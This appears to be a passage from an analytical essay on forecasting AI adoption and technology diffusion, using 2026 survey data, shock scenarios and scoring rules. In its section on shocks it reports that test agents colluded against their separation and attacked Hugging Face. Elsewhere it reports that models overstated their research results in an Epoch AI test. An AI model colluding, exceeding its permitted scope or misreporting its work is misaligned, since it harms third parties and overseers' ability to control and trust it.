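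Revenue also exceeded forecasts, but by a much smaller margin, and AI's share of work tasks was slightly higher than forecast. Most forecasters have been right so far about GDP and employment. The clearest overestimates were about whole occupations, such as radiology, and about the exact dates that company leaders gave.

The forecasting error thus depended on how much else had to change. A proof is finished once it passes the check, but a hospital adopting AI must also buy the software, reorganise its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The AI Impacts survey shows an extreme form of this distinction, with a median date of 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for AI that can fully automate every occupation. Portfolio reports that even the people who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

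The mathematics episode is therefore a good reason to expect other easily checked abilities sooner, but a much weaker reason to bring forward forecasts about jobs or growth. AI research is the most important uncertain case. Much of it consists of experiments that a computer can run and score, and Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should carry over to it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, cites a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI, and calculates that this speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI would outperform the best human AI researchers before 2029. By November all the forecasters in his group thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately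 slowed down.

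## Which of these mechanisms apply to the adoption of AI

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in late 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Most people who use AI at work still use it for a small part of what they do, so adoption may be further from the end of its S-curve than the number of users suggests. How fast they come to rely on it depends partly on which mechanisms behind earlier surges apply to AI.

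### How far AI has spread

The best American figures on individuals' use of AI come from a regular survey of adults aged 18 to 64. St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that the share using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026, while the share of workers using it for their jobs rose from 33% to 45%. According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, workers used AI in 6.3% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026 and estimated that it saved them time equal to 2.2% of all work hours. That is about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week for the average worker, including those who never use AI.

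Estimates for businesses vary far more, because surveys count different firms and different kinds of use.

| Businesses counted | When | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| All US firms with employees | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US firms with 250 or more employees | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Customers of the card company Ramp that pay for AI | October 2026 | 56.8% |
| US firms in a survey of executives | Winter 2025–26 | 78% |
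| Alumni of a Goldman Sachs programme for small firms | August 2026 | 86% |

The first two figures come from the Census Bureau, which asks a representative sample of firms whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the bureau's data and shows a rise from 17.3% of firms in November 2025. Willison (2026) plotted the figures by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. In the total, a shop with three employees counts as much as a bank with 30,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the same survey, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

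The higher figures come from less representative samples or broader definitions of AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents Ramp's result as more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's data cover only its own customers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 6,000 executives in four countries and included older techniques, such as machine learning for data processing, in its count (@IT, *AIで生産性は上がらない？*, 2026).

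Under the logistic formula, the rise in the Census figure implies a growth rate of about 0.5 a year if every firm eventually uses AI. That is the same as hybrid corn's rate in Georgia and half its rate in Iowa. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% of firms would take nearly nine years. The share of work hours that AI assists rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in under two years, which implies a growth rate of about 0.26. At that rate, AI would not assist half of all hours until around 2037. Nobody knows the real ceilings, so these numbers describe the present pace and are poor forecasts.

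Observers have already announced a plateau in AI adoption once. In late 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that use at the largest American firms had fallen sharply and that other surveys also showed growth slowing. The Census figure, which has been based on a broader question since that November, has risen seven points in eleven months. In autumn 2026, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* suggested that adoption was again near the top of the S-curve, because few new firms were starting to pay for AI. That may be true of Ramp's customers, but three-quarters of American firms still report not using AI.

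### Trying AI and depending on it

In the Goldman Sachs survey, 86% of firms used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

The St. Louis Fed economists found the same pattern among workers. They showed nearly 14,000 people the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asked which ones they performed and which ones AI regularly helped with. In more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the workers who perform the task use AI for it, but that share reaches half in fewer than 3% of tasks. Truck drivers and people who draw blood reported no AI use for these tasks, as one would expect. But medical secretaries, who work mostly on screens, use AI much less than predicted (17%, against a predicted 61%), probably because of privacy rules and the cost of errors.

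Spending is even more uneven. In October 2026 the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Among the top 1% of spenders, mostly venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services, the median was $10,200, over 600 times as much. That 1% accounts for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic.

Ramp's economists also looked for *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. If agents ran around the clock, Sunday would account for a seventh of the week's AI use, or about 14%. Freedom Bunker reports that Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of ordinary card payments. Employees therefore still seem to start most AI work themselves.

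Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, suggest the opposite. Agents there process about five times as many tokens (the word fragments by which companies meter AI) as people do, according to Inc. Russia. But over 85% of the agents' tokens are text that the model rereads at each step, and *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) notes that such services attract sophisticated, heavy users. The two findings are also compatible, because an agent that an engineer starts on Monday morning may do hours of work and still stop when the engineer goes home.

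Firms say they depend on AI more than their spending on it suggests. *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border Business, 2026) cites a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in which 78% of small firms using AI said that limiting their access to it would slow their growth. A firm that pays $16 a month per employee for AI might well miss it, but could probably go back to its old methods within days.

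### Effects on productivity and jobs

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. They answered by January 2026, before much of that year's progress in AI. A later survey of American executives, reported in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), found positive effects, though the gains economists could measure were smaller than those the executives perceived.

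Workers' own estimates of the time AI saves them help explain why national statistics show so little effect. The estimated saving rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of work hours in less than two years. Even if workers turned every saved minute into output, that increase would add only about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth.

*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth in both Europe and the United States, but it does not claim that AI is the cause. Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Building data centres has had a bigger effect on GDP. Second Thoughts' *Anecdotes Everywhere, Evidence Almost Nowhere* (2026) cites a federal estimate that AI-related investment added almost a percentage point to growth in early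 and mid-2025, although imported equipment offsets much of this in some quarters.

The clearest sign of job losses is limited to early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. A study cited by Second Thoughts found employment 16% lower in this group, which made up about 7% of the workers studied. Employers may be cutting jobs mainly by leaving them unfilled. Small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off, according to PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*.

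### Prices fall fast, but integration is expensive

Solar panels got about 10% cheaper each year. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make AI models three times more efficient each year, which would cut the cost of a given result by two-thirds. The average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell by 21% in October 2026.

Their spending rose by only 1.65% that month. Ramp's co-chief executive said the *Jevons paradox*, the tendency of total spending on something to rise when it gets cheaper, had broken. But if spending rose by 1.65% while the price fell by 21%, use must have grown by nearly 30%. Slow growth in spending is a problem for companies that need revenue, but it is weak evidence against the spread of the technology.

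The price of AI may already have fallen below the break-even price for customer service. Customer service teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Engineering still accounts for 72%. Answering customers' questions does not usually require the best model, so cheap models suit this work.

For most other firms, tokens are a small part of the cost. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) distinguishes the price of running a model from the one-off cost of fitting it into a firm's systems, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose AI saves a firm $100,000 of work a year, tokens cost $20,000 a year, and integration costs $300,000. The project pays for itself in 3.75 years. Halving the token price shortens this to 3.3 years, while halving the integration cost shortens it to 1.9 years. The fast fall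 in token prices therefore helps heavy users much more than it helps a typical firm.

Better models may not persuade these firms either. A month after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the strongest model on the market, it made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from the company, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis*. It cost about twice as much as OpenAI's best model, and most buyers evidently did not need the extra capability.

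### Investors have replaced governments

AI has a close equivalent to the advance payments that built penicillin plants and vaccine factories, but private investors provide most of the money. Mint put big technology firms' planned spending on AI infrastructure at $5 trillion by 2030. By comparison, the contracts that the US Defense Department announced with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 were worth at most $200 million each.

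AI investors build early because they expect a profit, and they can leave if revenue disappoints. In this respect, their support is less dependable than a government's; the US Army would have kept buying penicillin whatever it cost. JPMorgan Chase estimated that this investment requires about $650 billion a year in AI revenue, thirteen times the level of late 2025. Money remains plentiful for now, but it already depends on how each company is doing. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, while OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion after giving up on a target of $30 billion.

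### Rivalry between firms and between states

Competition among AI companies spreads the technology by lowering its price. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, increased its share of Ramp's customers from about 4% to 6.3% in October, and Ramp expects this to put more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices.

Rivalry is much weaker among firms that buy AI than it was between the armies in Ukraine. A firm without AI loses customers only if AI makes its rivals noticeably cheaper or better, and few executives have seen gains of that size. Some small firms face a more direct threat because their customers can use AI instead of their services. In the PYMNTS survey, frequent users of AI estimated that they lose 7% of revenue this way.

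Rivalry between states could spread AI faster, because a government can order its army and agencies to use it, but rivalry could also cut off the supply of chips. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gave a 30% chance that war would derail the technology before 2043. Its main example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, after which sanctions alone would stop most of the world's production of AI chips. Drone production is less exposed to this kind of disruption, because many civilian factories make the parts.

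### Forced trial without a crisis

The London Underground strike made commuters try new routes, and employers can similarly require workers to try AI. Managers at Meta and Shopify have begun to count AI use in performance reviews, and workers at Meta and OpenAI compete on internal leaderboards that rank them by tokens used, as Deccan Herald's *Tokenmaxxing* describes. Bick and colleagues find that AI adoption within and across countries is closely linked to whether firms encourage it.

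People seem to learn from trying AI. Workers who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, even among people who do similar work, and St. Louis Fed economists attribute this partly to learning. Selection probably explains some of the difference, because people who found AI useful from the start were more likely to keep using it. A leaderboard that ranks engineers by the tokens they use is a bad way to find out whether AI helps, because it rewards wasteful use.

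Complementarity matters less than it did for phone payments in India. A worker can benefit from a chatbot even if nobody else in the office has one, so users don't have to wait for each other to adopt it, and a short disruption can't speed adoption by ending such a wait. But the steps within a firm do depend on each other. An AI system that prepares a contract in a minute saves little time if the lawyer who must approve it is busy until next week.

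### Recessions

No shock has yet stopped people from working without AI in the way that lockdowns stopped them from working in offices. A recession might come closest, because it stops firms from hiring. Firms also lose less output by reorganising work in a slump, when they have fewer orders to fill.

In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that essentially all of the recent decline in American routine jobs, such as clerical and factory work, happened in recessions. Firms did not bring these jobs back in the recoveries.

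Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn (2018) tested the idea in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* by using online job adverts to compare American cities that the 2007–09 recession hit hard with cities that it hit less. Employers in the hard-hit cities raised their skill requirements, which were still higher at the end of 2015. Firms that raised them also tended to invest more in equipment. The effect was strongest in routine office work. Employers being choosier when many people need jobs would not explain why the higher requirements lasted so long after the recession.

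The pattern may be specific to the United States. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2017) examined 71 recessions in 17 countries and found no sign that technology slowed job recovery elsewhere.

If AI follows the American pattern, a recession would speed up its use in offices. Firms that already hire fewer people because of AI would cut hiring further, and find out which tasks they could manage without new staff. But a recession would also reduce the money available for training new models. AI investment provides so much of American growth that its collapse could start a recession, and leave behind data centres that their owners would rent out cheaply. Use of existing models would then rise while progress towards better ones slowed.

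### A technology that may help install itself

AI can write software, including the software for training new models and for connecting them to a firm's records. If it gets good at this, both its progress and its adoption could accelerate without any outside shock. Hybrid corn and solar panels could not speed up their own development or adoption this way, because people had to breed better corn and still have to install the panels.

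The evidence from 2026 on whether AI is speeding up its own development is mixed. The strongest evidence that it is comes from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. He may have been describing newer work, but the October statement was based on measurements.

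Epoch AI (2026) tested this more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. AI can evidently do much of the work of research before it can choose a good research direction.

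Faster software also leaves other delays in place. Suppose introducing AI in a hospital takes five years, and software accounts for a fraction f of that time. If AI makes the software work s times faster, the whole project takes

5 × (1 − f + f/s) years

If software speeds up 40% of a five-year project tenfold, the project still takes 3.2 years. Even infinitely fast software would leave 3 years of approvals, training and contracts. The economist Luis Garicano makes this argument in Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. He expects AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution, but points out that even if AI produced many new cancer drugs, they would still have to go through years of clinical trials.

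Garicano's argument is weaker if f can rise. If AI also learned to write the safety case, train the staff and draft the contracts, f might reach 80%, and the same tenfold speed-up would cut five years to 1.4. Much of the disagreement about AI's future is about how high f can rise.

### What each side would have to see

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a long chain of causes separates a new ability from its effects on society. They think AI cannot remove much of this delay by improving its own design, because many limits on AI lie outside the system. Their argument does not depend on slow technical progress, so AI's mathematical results in 2026 do not refute it. It would be refuted if hospitals, courts and banks handed important decisions to AI within a year or two of a new model's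 release. Narayanan and Kapoor call their core claim very weak and say many readers find it almost tautological. Slow adoption so far therefore does little to confirm their stronger expectation that adoption will stay slow for decades.

Lee Vinsel, who studies how people take up technologies, reaches a similar view in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026). He calls the pattern so far totally normal and even boring. A few enthusiasts show what is possible, and most people follow slowly once they can see that something is useful. The growth rates calculated above support him. If firms started running large operations with agents that few of their employees had learned to use, and Sunday's share of use rose towards 14%, adoption would no longer depend on this kind of social learning.

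The commentator Richard Hanania grants that people who predicted rapid technical progress have been right, which makes him more puzzled by the lack of growth and job losses. Electric motors took decades to raise factory productivity, so a four-year lag since ChatGPT is not very strange. But anyone who tells Hanania to wait should say how long and what to look for. Soto and colleagues suggest signs such as a lasting change in employment among the most exposed workers and a widening productivity gap between industries that AI affects a lot and those it affects little.

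Second Thoughts compares AI adoption to Covid-19 in early 2020, when cases were few but multiplying. By the time of the comparison, Anthropic's annual revenue had grown from $1 billion to $47 billion in about a year and a half, but was still only 0.037% of the world economy. Growth this fast can make something matter a great deal soon after it was too small to notice, but the comparison doesn't show that AI will, because many fast-growing businesses stop growing long before they change the economy.

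Tom Davidson expects later lags to be shorter than earlier ones. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, he argued that AI which can do some of the work of research speeds up the development of AI that can do the rest. He gave even odds that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in less than three years. He counted AI as able to do a task if firms could profitably hand it over within a year, whether or not they had done so. His estimate therefore leaves out part of the delay that Vinsel studies. If AI wrote nearly all the code at the leading laboratories for several more years without speeding up their progress, that would be strong evidence against his view. Sarma and colleagues say that forecasters with long timelines should revise them if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks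 on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defend the lowest estimate, a 0.4% chance by 2043 of AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They see no precedent for several of the required developments happening that fast. They multiply ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps. The lowest is a 16% chance that running such a system will cost less than $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work. They give a 38% chance of avoiding all five possible derailments (regulation, deliberate delay prompted by AI, war, pandemic and depression), so removing those risks would raise the estimate only to about 1%.

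Their method makes the forecast easy to update. A reader who now thinks that the necessary algorithms and fast learning are certain, and that cheap operation is 80% likely, gets about 8%. Most of the remaining doubt comes from robots, chip factories and derailments. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. If one breakthrough makes several steps easier at once, the true probability is higher unless each estimate already allows for that. Achieving several steps in quick succession would be evidence against their forecast, especially if they included cheap and capable robots, which depend least on progress in software.

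### Shocks against AI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging inadequate safeguards.

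Customers hardly reacted to the attack. The share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI rose from 39.7% in July to 40.6% in October. Anthropic's share and the total also rose, so buyers do not seem to have turned away from AI in general. The attack has instead affected the AI companies. OpenAI says its stricter safety requirements are slowing releases.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in safety tests, according to Reuters, though a successor came out in November. The US government had earlier briefly delayed the release of Claude Fable 5. Such delays barely affect current adoption, because so few businesses use the strongest model. Longer delays could widen the gap between capability and adoption. Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their best internal models can be released safely. A company that withholds such a model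 can still use it for research, so the technology could keep improving while the public saw little change.

Opposition to data centres affects the supply of AI. On 3 November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. Developers can build elsewhere, so the opposition will probably delay construction and raise costs. Delays and higher costs did more damage to American nuclear power than the Three Mile Island accident did.

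School bans work against adoption by keeping pupils from trying AI at school. Education Week reports that New York City has barred elementary and middle school pupils from using generative AI, and that Los Angeles has announced a moratorium for all students. Pupils can still use it at home, so the bans will probably affect how they learn to use AI more than whether they learn.

A serious accident could have much larger effects. *Hinges and crises* (Kulveit and technicalities, 2022) observes that crises can lead governments to adopt policies nobody would have considered before, such as the closed borders and stay-at-home orders of Covid-19. It treats the pandemic as a useful guide to an AI crisis only if that crisis unfolds over weeks or years, is at least partly visible, and leaves governments time to act. The policies a government then adopts depend heavily on what someone has already prepared.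 Governments might also divide over AI as they did over nuclear power after Fukushima, when Germany closed its reactors and China resumed building them.

Whether a crisis speeds up AI adoption therefore depends on what it makes scarce. A shortage of workers or a hiring freeze would push firms to use the models they already have. A war over Taiwan would increase military demand for AI but reduce the supply of chips to run it on. If people blamed an accident on AI, permission to use it would be harder to get, and lower token prices would not remove that obstacle.

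## How to allow for a shock in a forecast

A forecaster can estimate the probability of a crisis that would help a technology, and the effect it would have, and include both in the forecast. This is possible even though nobody can know which crisis will come next or when.

### Why always answering "no" scores well

Most claims that a new technology is about to change everything are wrong, so a commentator who rejects them all will have an excellent record. Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a futurist who denies every predicted upheaval and gets the best scores in the field. A rock carved with "nothing ever changes" would do just as well. The futurist is useless because people consult him mainly to learn about the exceptions.

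Alexander also imagines an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Its queens punish advisers who raise false alarms and promote those who always say the volcano is safe. After 500 years only the reassuring advisers are left, and nobody warns the last queen. The chance of at least one eruption in 500 years is about 39%, so advisers who never looked at the volcano would probably keep a perfect record.

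Agreement among such experts also creates false confidence. Someone who is 99.9% sure that nothing will happen may become 99.999% sure after several experts agree. If the experts all relied on the same rule of thumb, their agreement adds no evidence.

thezvi, in *Rock is Strong*, objects that the futurist would not have the best scores, because they would collapse the first time an unlikely change happened. That depends on the scoring rule. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If one claim in 1,000 comes true, a forecaster who always says 0% averages 0.001, and one who correctly says 0.1% averages 0.000999. The Brier score hardly separates them. A logarithmic score, by contrast, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0% to something that happened.

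thezvi is on firmer ground in pointing out that many upheavals are much more common than one in a thousand. Several countries have recently become dictatorships, for example. On questions like that, a flat "no" does badly under either rule.

### Adding the shock

The remedy is to forecast the two cases separately and weight each by its probability:

P(dominant) = P(shock) × P(dominant given shock) + P(no shock) × P(dominant given no shock)

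Suppose a helpful shock has a 10% chance of happening each year. The chance of five years without one is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance of at least one is 41%. Suppose also that the technology has a 40% chance of becoming dominant within the five years if a shock comes, and a 5% chance if none does. Its overall chance of becoming dominant is then 0.41 × 0.40 + 0.59 × 0.05, or about 19%, whereas a forecaster who ignores shocks would say 5%.

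If the true probability is q and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is

q × (1 − q) + (q − f)²

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for a wrong forecast. With q at 19.3%, the forecaster who includes shocks expects a score of 0.156, and the one who ignores them expects 0.176.

However, the forecaster who allows for shocks will usually score worse on a single question. There is an 81% chance that the technology does not become dominant, in which case the 5% forecast scores 0.003 and the 19% forecast 0.037. Even after ten such independent questions, the forecaster who ignores shocks has about a 40% chance of having the better average score. If all ten depend on the same shock, that chance rises to about 56%. A good record over a few calm years is therefore weak evidence that someone allows properly for shocks.

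The next table shows how the 19% forecast changes when one input is halved or doubled.

| Input | Starting value | Forecast if halved | Forecast if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a shock | 10% | 13% | 29% |
| Chance of dominance given a shock | 40% | 11% | 36% |
| Chance of dominance given no shock | 5% | 18% | 22% |

The chance that a technology becomes dominant if a shock occurs matters most. It is also the easiest of the three to research in advance, because it depends largely on the state of the technology.

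A shock in the fifth year leaves no time for adoption. If the technology needs two years, as hybrid corn and synthetic rubber roughly did, the shock has to come within the first three, and the forecast falls to about 14%. The shock must also help this technology in this place. The 1973 oil shock, for example, launched France's reactor programme but helped to end the American one.

### Signs visible beforehand

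The successful cases suggest five signs that a technology would do well in a shock. Such signs are easy to find once a technology has succeeded, so each one needs checking against a technology that failed.

| Sign | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | mRNA vaccines, already tested in volunteers | Videophones, on show in 1964 |
| Steady fall in cost | Solar power in Pakistan after 2022 | Solar power in the US after 1973 |
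| Committed niche users | Digital wallets near Indian cities that already used them | Virtual reality in the 1990s |
| Capacity that can grow fast | Drones, built from civilian parts | US synthetic fuels, which needed $4 billion plants |
| Removable legal barrier | Synthetic rubber, once firms shared patents | Telehealth, once Medicare lifted its limits |

Of the five failures, only the synthetic fuels programme lacked the sign it is paired with. The other four had theirs and still failed, so none of those signs is enough by itself, but the failures suggest how to make them more useful.

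A prototype has to do the job well enough for ordinary users. Gwern, in *Timing Technology*, thinks early videophones failed because they weren't good enough, since people later took to video calls on their phones. People used to say the videophone failed because nobody wanted to put on makeup before a call. A falling cost helps only if the technology is already close to its break-even price, as solar panels were in Pakistan in 2022 but not in the United States in the 1970s.

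Niche users show that somebody values a technology, but they can't remove every obstacle to its spread. Virtual reality kept its enthusiasts for decades while sensors, displays and batteries were still too expensive. Removing a legal barrier works only when little else stands in the way. Rubber makers already had a usable recipe and a government buyer, but most doctors still had to examine their patients in person.

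Fast-growing capacity is the best of the five on this test, but French nuclear power succeeded without it.

To turn a sign into a probability, a forecaster needs to know how often failures had it too. Suppose nine in ten successes and six in ten failures had a prototype. Finding a prototype then multiplies the odds of success by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises a 40% chance to 50%. Five independent signs of that strength would raise the same 40% chance to 84%. The real figure would be lower because the signs overlap. For example, a technology with committed users nearly always has a working prototype. Nobody has measured these frequencies, and a forecaster can't estimate them from ten hand-picked cases.

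### Knowing what will happen but not when

Gwern argues that forecasters often foresee what will happen but rarely when. His main example comes from Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers described much of ordinary life in the 2000s, including pocket computers. Few got rich from these predictions, because they were years too early or too late. One analyst expected smartphones to take off in 2004 and was repeatedly disappointed before their use suddenly soared.

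Timing is hard partly because the last obstacle often lies in another field. Virtual reality researchers could not make displays and batteries cheap by working harder on virtual reality. They also had little reason to say that their field should shut down for twenty years. Entrepreneurs keep trying too early because whoever arrives at the right moment may take the whole market. According to Gwern, the United States had 272 car companies in 1909, and three came to dominate.

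The forecasts in Brand's book may be unusually good, since most of the technology forecasts that Mullins checked failed. But Fye and colleagues found that experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when, which supports Gwern's main point.

He concludes that society should keep many options open and retry failed ideas, waiting longer after each failure. He compares this to *Thompson sampling*, which chooses each option in proportion to its chance of being the best. An idea with a 5% chance of being best would get about one attempt in twenty, instead of none. Early prototypes are worth building even if they cannot sell, because they reveal which obstacle to work on.

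The same reasoning applies to preparing for a shock. In the worked example, a shock has a 10% chance of coming each year and the technology then has a 40% chance of taking off, so each year there is a 4% chance that preparation will be useful. Staying ready is worthwhile if it would save more than 25 times its yearly cost when the technology takes off. This calculation doesn't require predicting when the shock will come. A run of years without a shock doesn't make one more likely unless there is reason to think that pressure is building.

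Asking "whether" and "when" in a single question can mislead readers. The Forecasting Research Institute separated them in a 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree it existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% several years after 2050.

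### A dated question about AI

The institute's panel has also forecast the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist. According to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, the experts' median forecasts, made before November 2025, were 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. The method can be applied to the stricter question of whether the share will reach 20% in 2030.

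The first step is to forecast the share without a shock. It was 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. At its recent growth rate of 0.26 a year, the logistic formula gives about 16% by mid-2030. Reaching 20% by then would need a rate of 0.33. A 30% chance of that seems reasonable, but this is a judgement about whether growth will speed up.

The second step is to choose the shocks. The United States has had 12 recessions since 1948, so one begins in about 15% of years. A recession would probably have to begin by the end of 2028 to change much by 2030, and the chance of that is 28%. It might push firms to use AI instead of hiring, as earlier recessions pushed them to use other office technology, so the chance of the share reaching 20% might rise to 40%. A shock can also reduce adoption. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an accident leads to strict limits on AI, and that the share would then have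 only a 10% chance of reaching 20%.

| Case | Chance of the case | Chance of reaching 20% | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits after an accident | 10% | 10% | 1 point |
| Recession without strict limits | 25% | 40% | 10 points |
| Neither | 65% | 30% | 19.5 points |

The total is just over 30%, almost the same as the forecast without any shocks, because the two shocks roughly cancel out. Doubling the chance of a recession adds only 2.5 points, while raising the chance in the "neither" row from 30% to 50% adds 13. Unlike in the earlier example, ordinary growth matters more here than a recession would, because AI is already spreading quickly.

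Other forecasts suggest that 30% is too low. The experts' median of 18% implies that they put the chance of exceeding 20% somewhat below half. Traders on Manifold, a play-money market, put it at about 57% if their "Other" category means more than half of all hours. Very few people have traded on the question, though. Adding ten points to the recession and "neither" rows to give these views some weight would bring the total to about 40%.

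Forecasters can check the trend over shorter periods against firms' own plans. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared what firms expected with what they did six months later. In 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, and it grew by 14%. In late 2025, more than 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys from December to May, 20 to 23% expected to use AI within six months. The actual share in early October was 24.6%, so firms may now be underestimating their own adoption.

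A question with a fixed date also needs a stable measure. When the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, the reported share of firms using AI rose without any firm changing its behaviour. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the old wording covered only AI used in "producing goods or services". The 2030 question allows for such problems by letting a panel choose a similar study if necessary, so even deciding what happened involves judgement.

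### How forecasting projects use conditions

Surveys of AI's economic effects now include forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) also asked how likely each scenario was by 2030. The economists' average probabilities were 39% for slow progress, 47% for moderate and 14% for rapid. The researchers contacted people whose answers contradicted one another and let them revise.

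For example, the economists' median forecast for the share of adults in the labour force in 2030 was 61.5% under slow progress, 59.3% under rapid progress and 61.0% overall. By the formula, these are consistent if the forecast under moderate progress is about 61.1%, which is plausible because it lies between the slow and rapid forecasts. Medians need not average exactly, but a required value of 65% would have revealed a mistake.

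Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. More evidence about the speed of AI progress would therefore leave much of their disagreement unresolved.

Choosing the right conditions is a separate problem. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about events that would change their estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then gave the probability of each event and their estimate of the risk with and without it. A question scored highly if the event was reasonably likely and would change the estimate a lot. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones on forecasting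 sites. But even the best question scored only about 6% of the maximum, the sample was tiny, and the interviews took a lot of work.

Metaculus opened four of these pairs to the public in *Conditional Trees* (2024). Each forecaster gives one probability of extinction if the earlier event happens and another if it does not. This makes disagreements easier to locate. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that one forecaster can borrow another's structure, enter different probabilities and see how the answer changes.

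Only one forecast in each pair can be scored, because only one of the two conditions will occur. A forecast of what would happen in a recession remains untested if there is no recession. Forecasters could learn how good they are at conditional forecasts by making many of them, about different technologies and shocks, and scoring those whose conditions are met.

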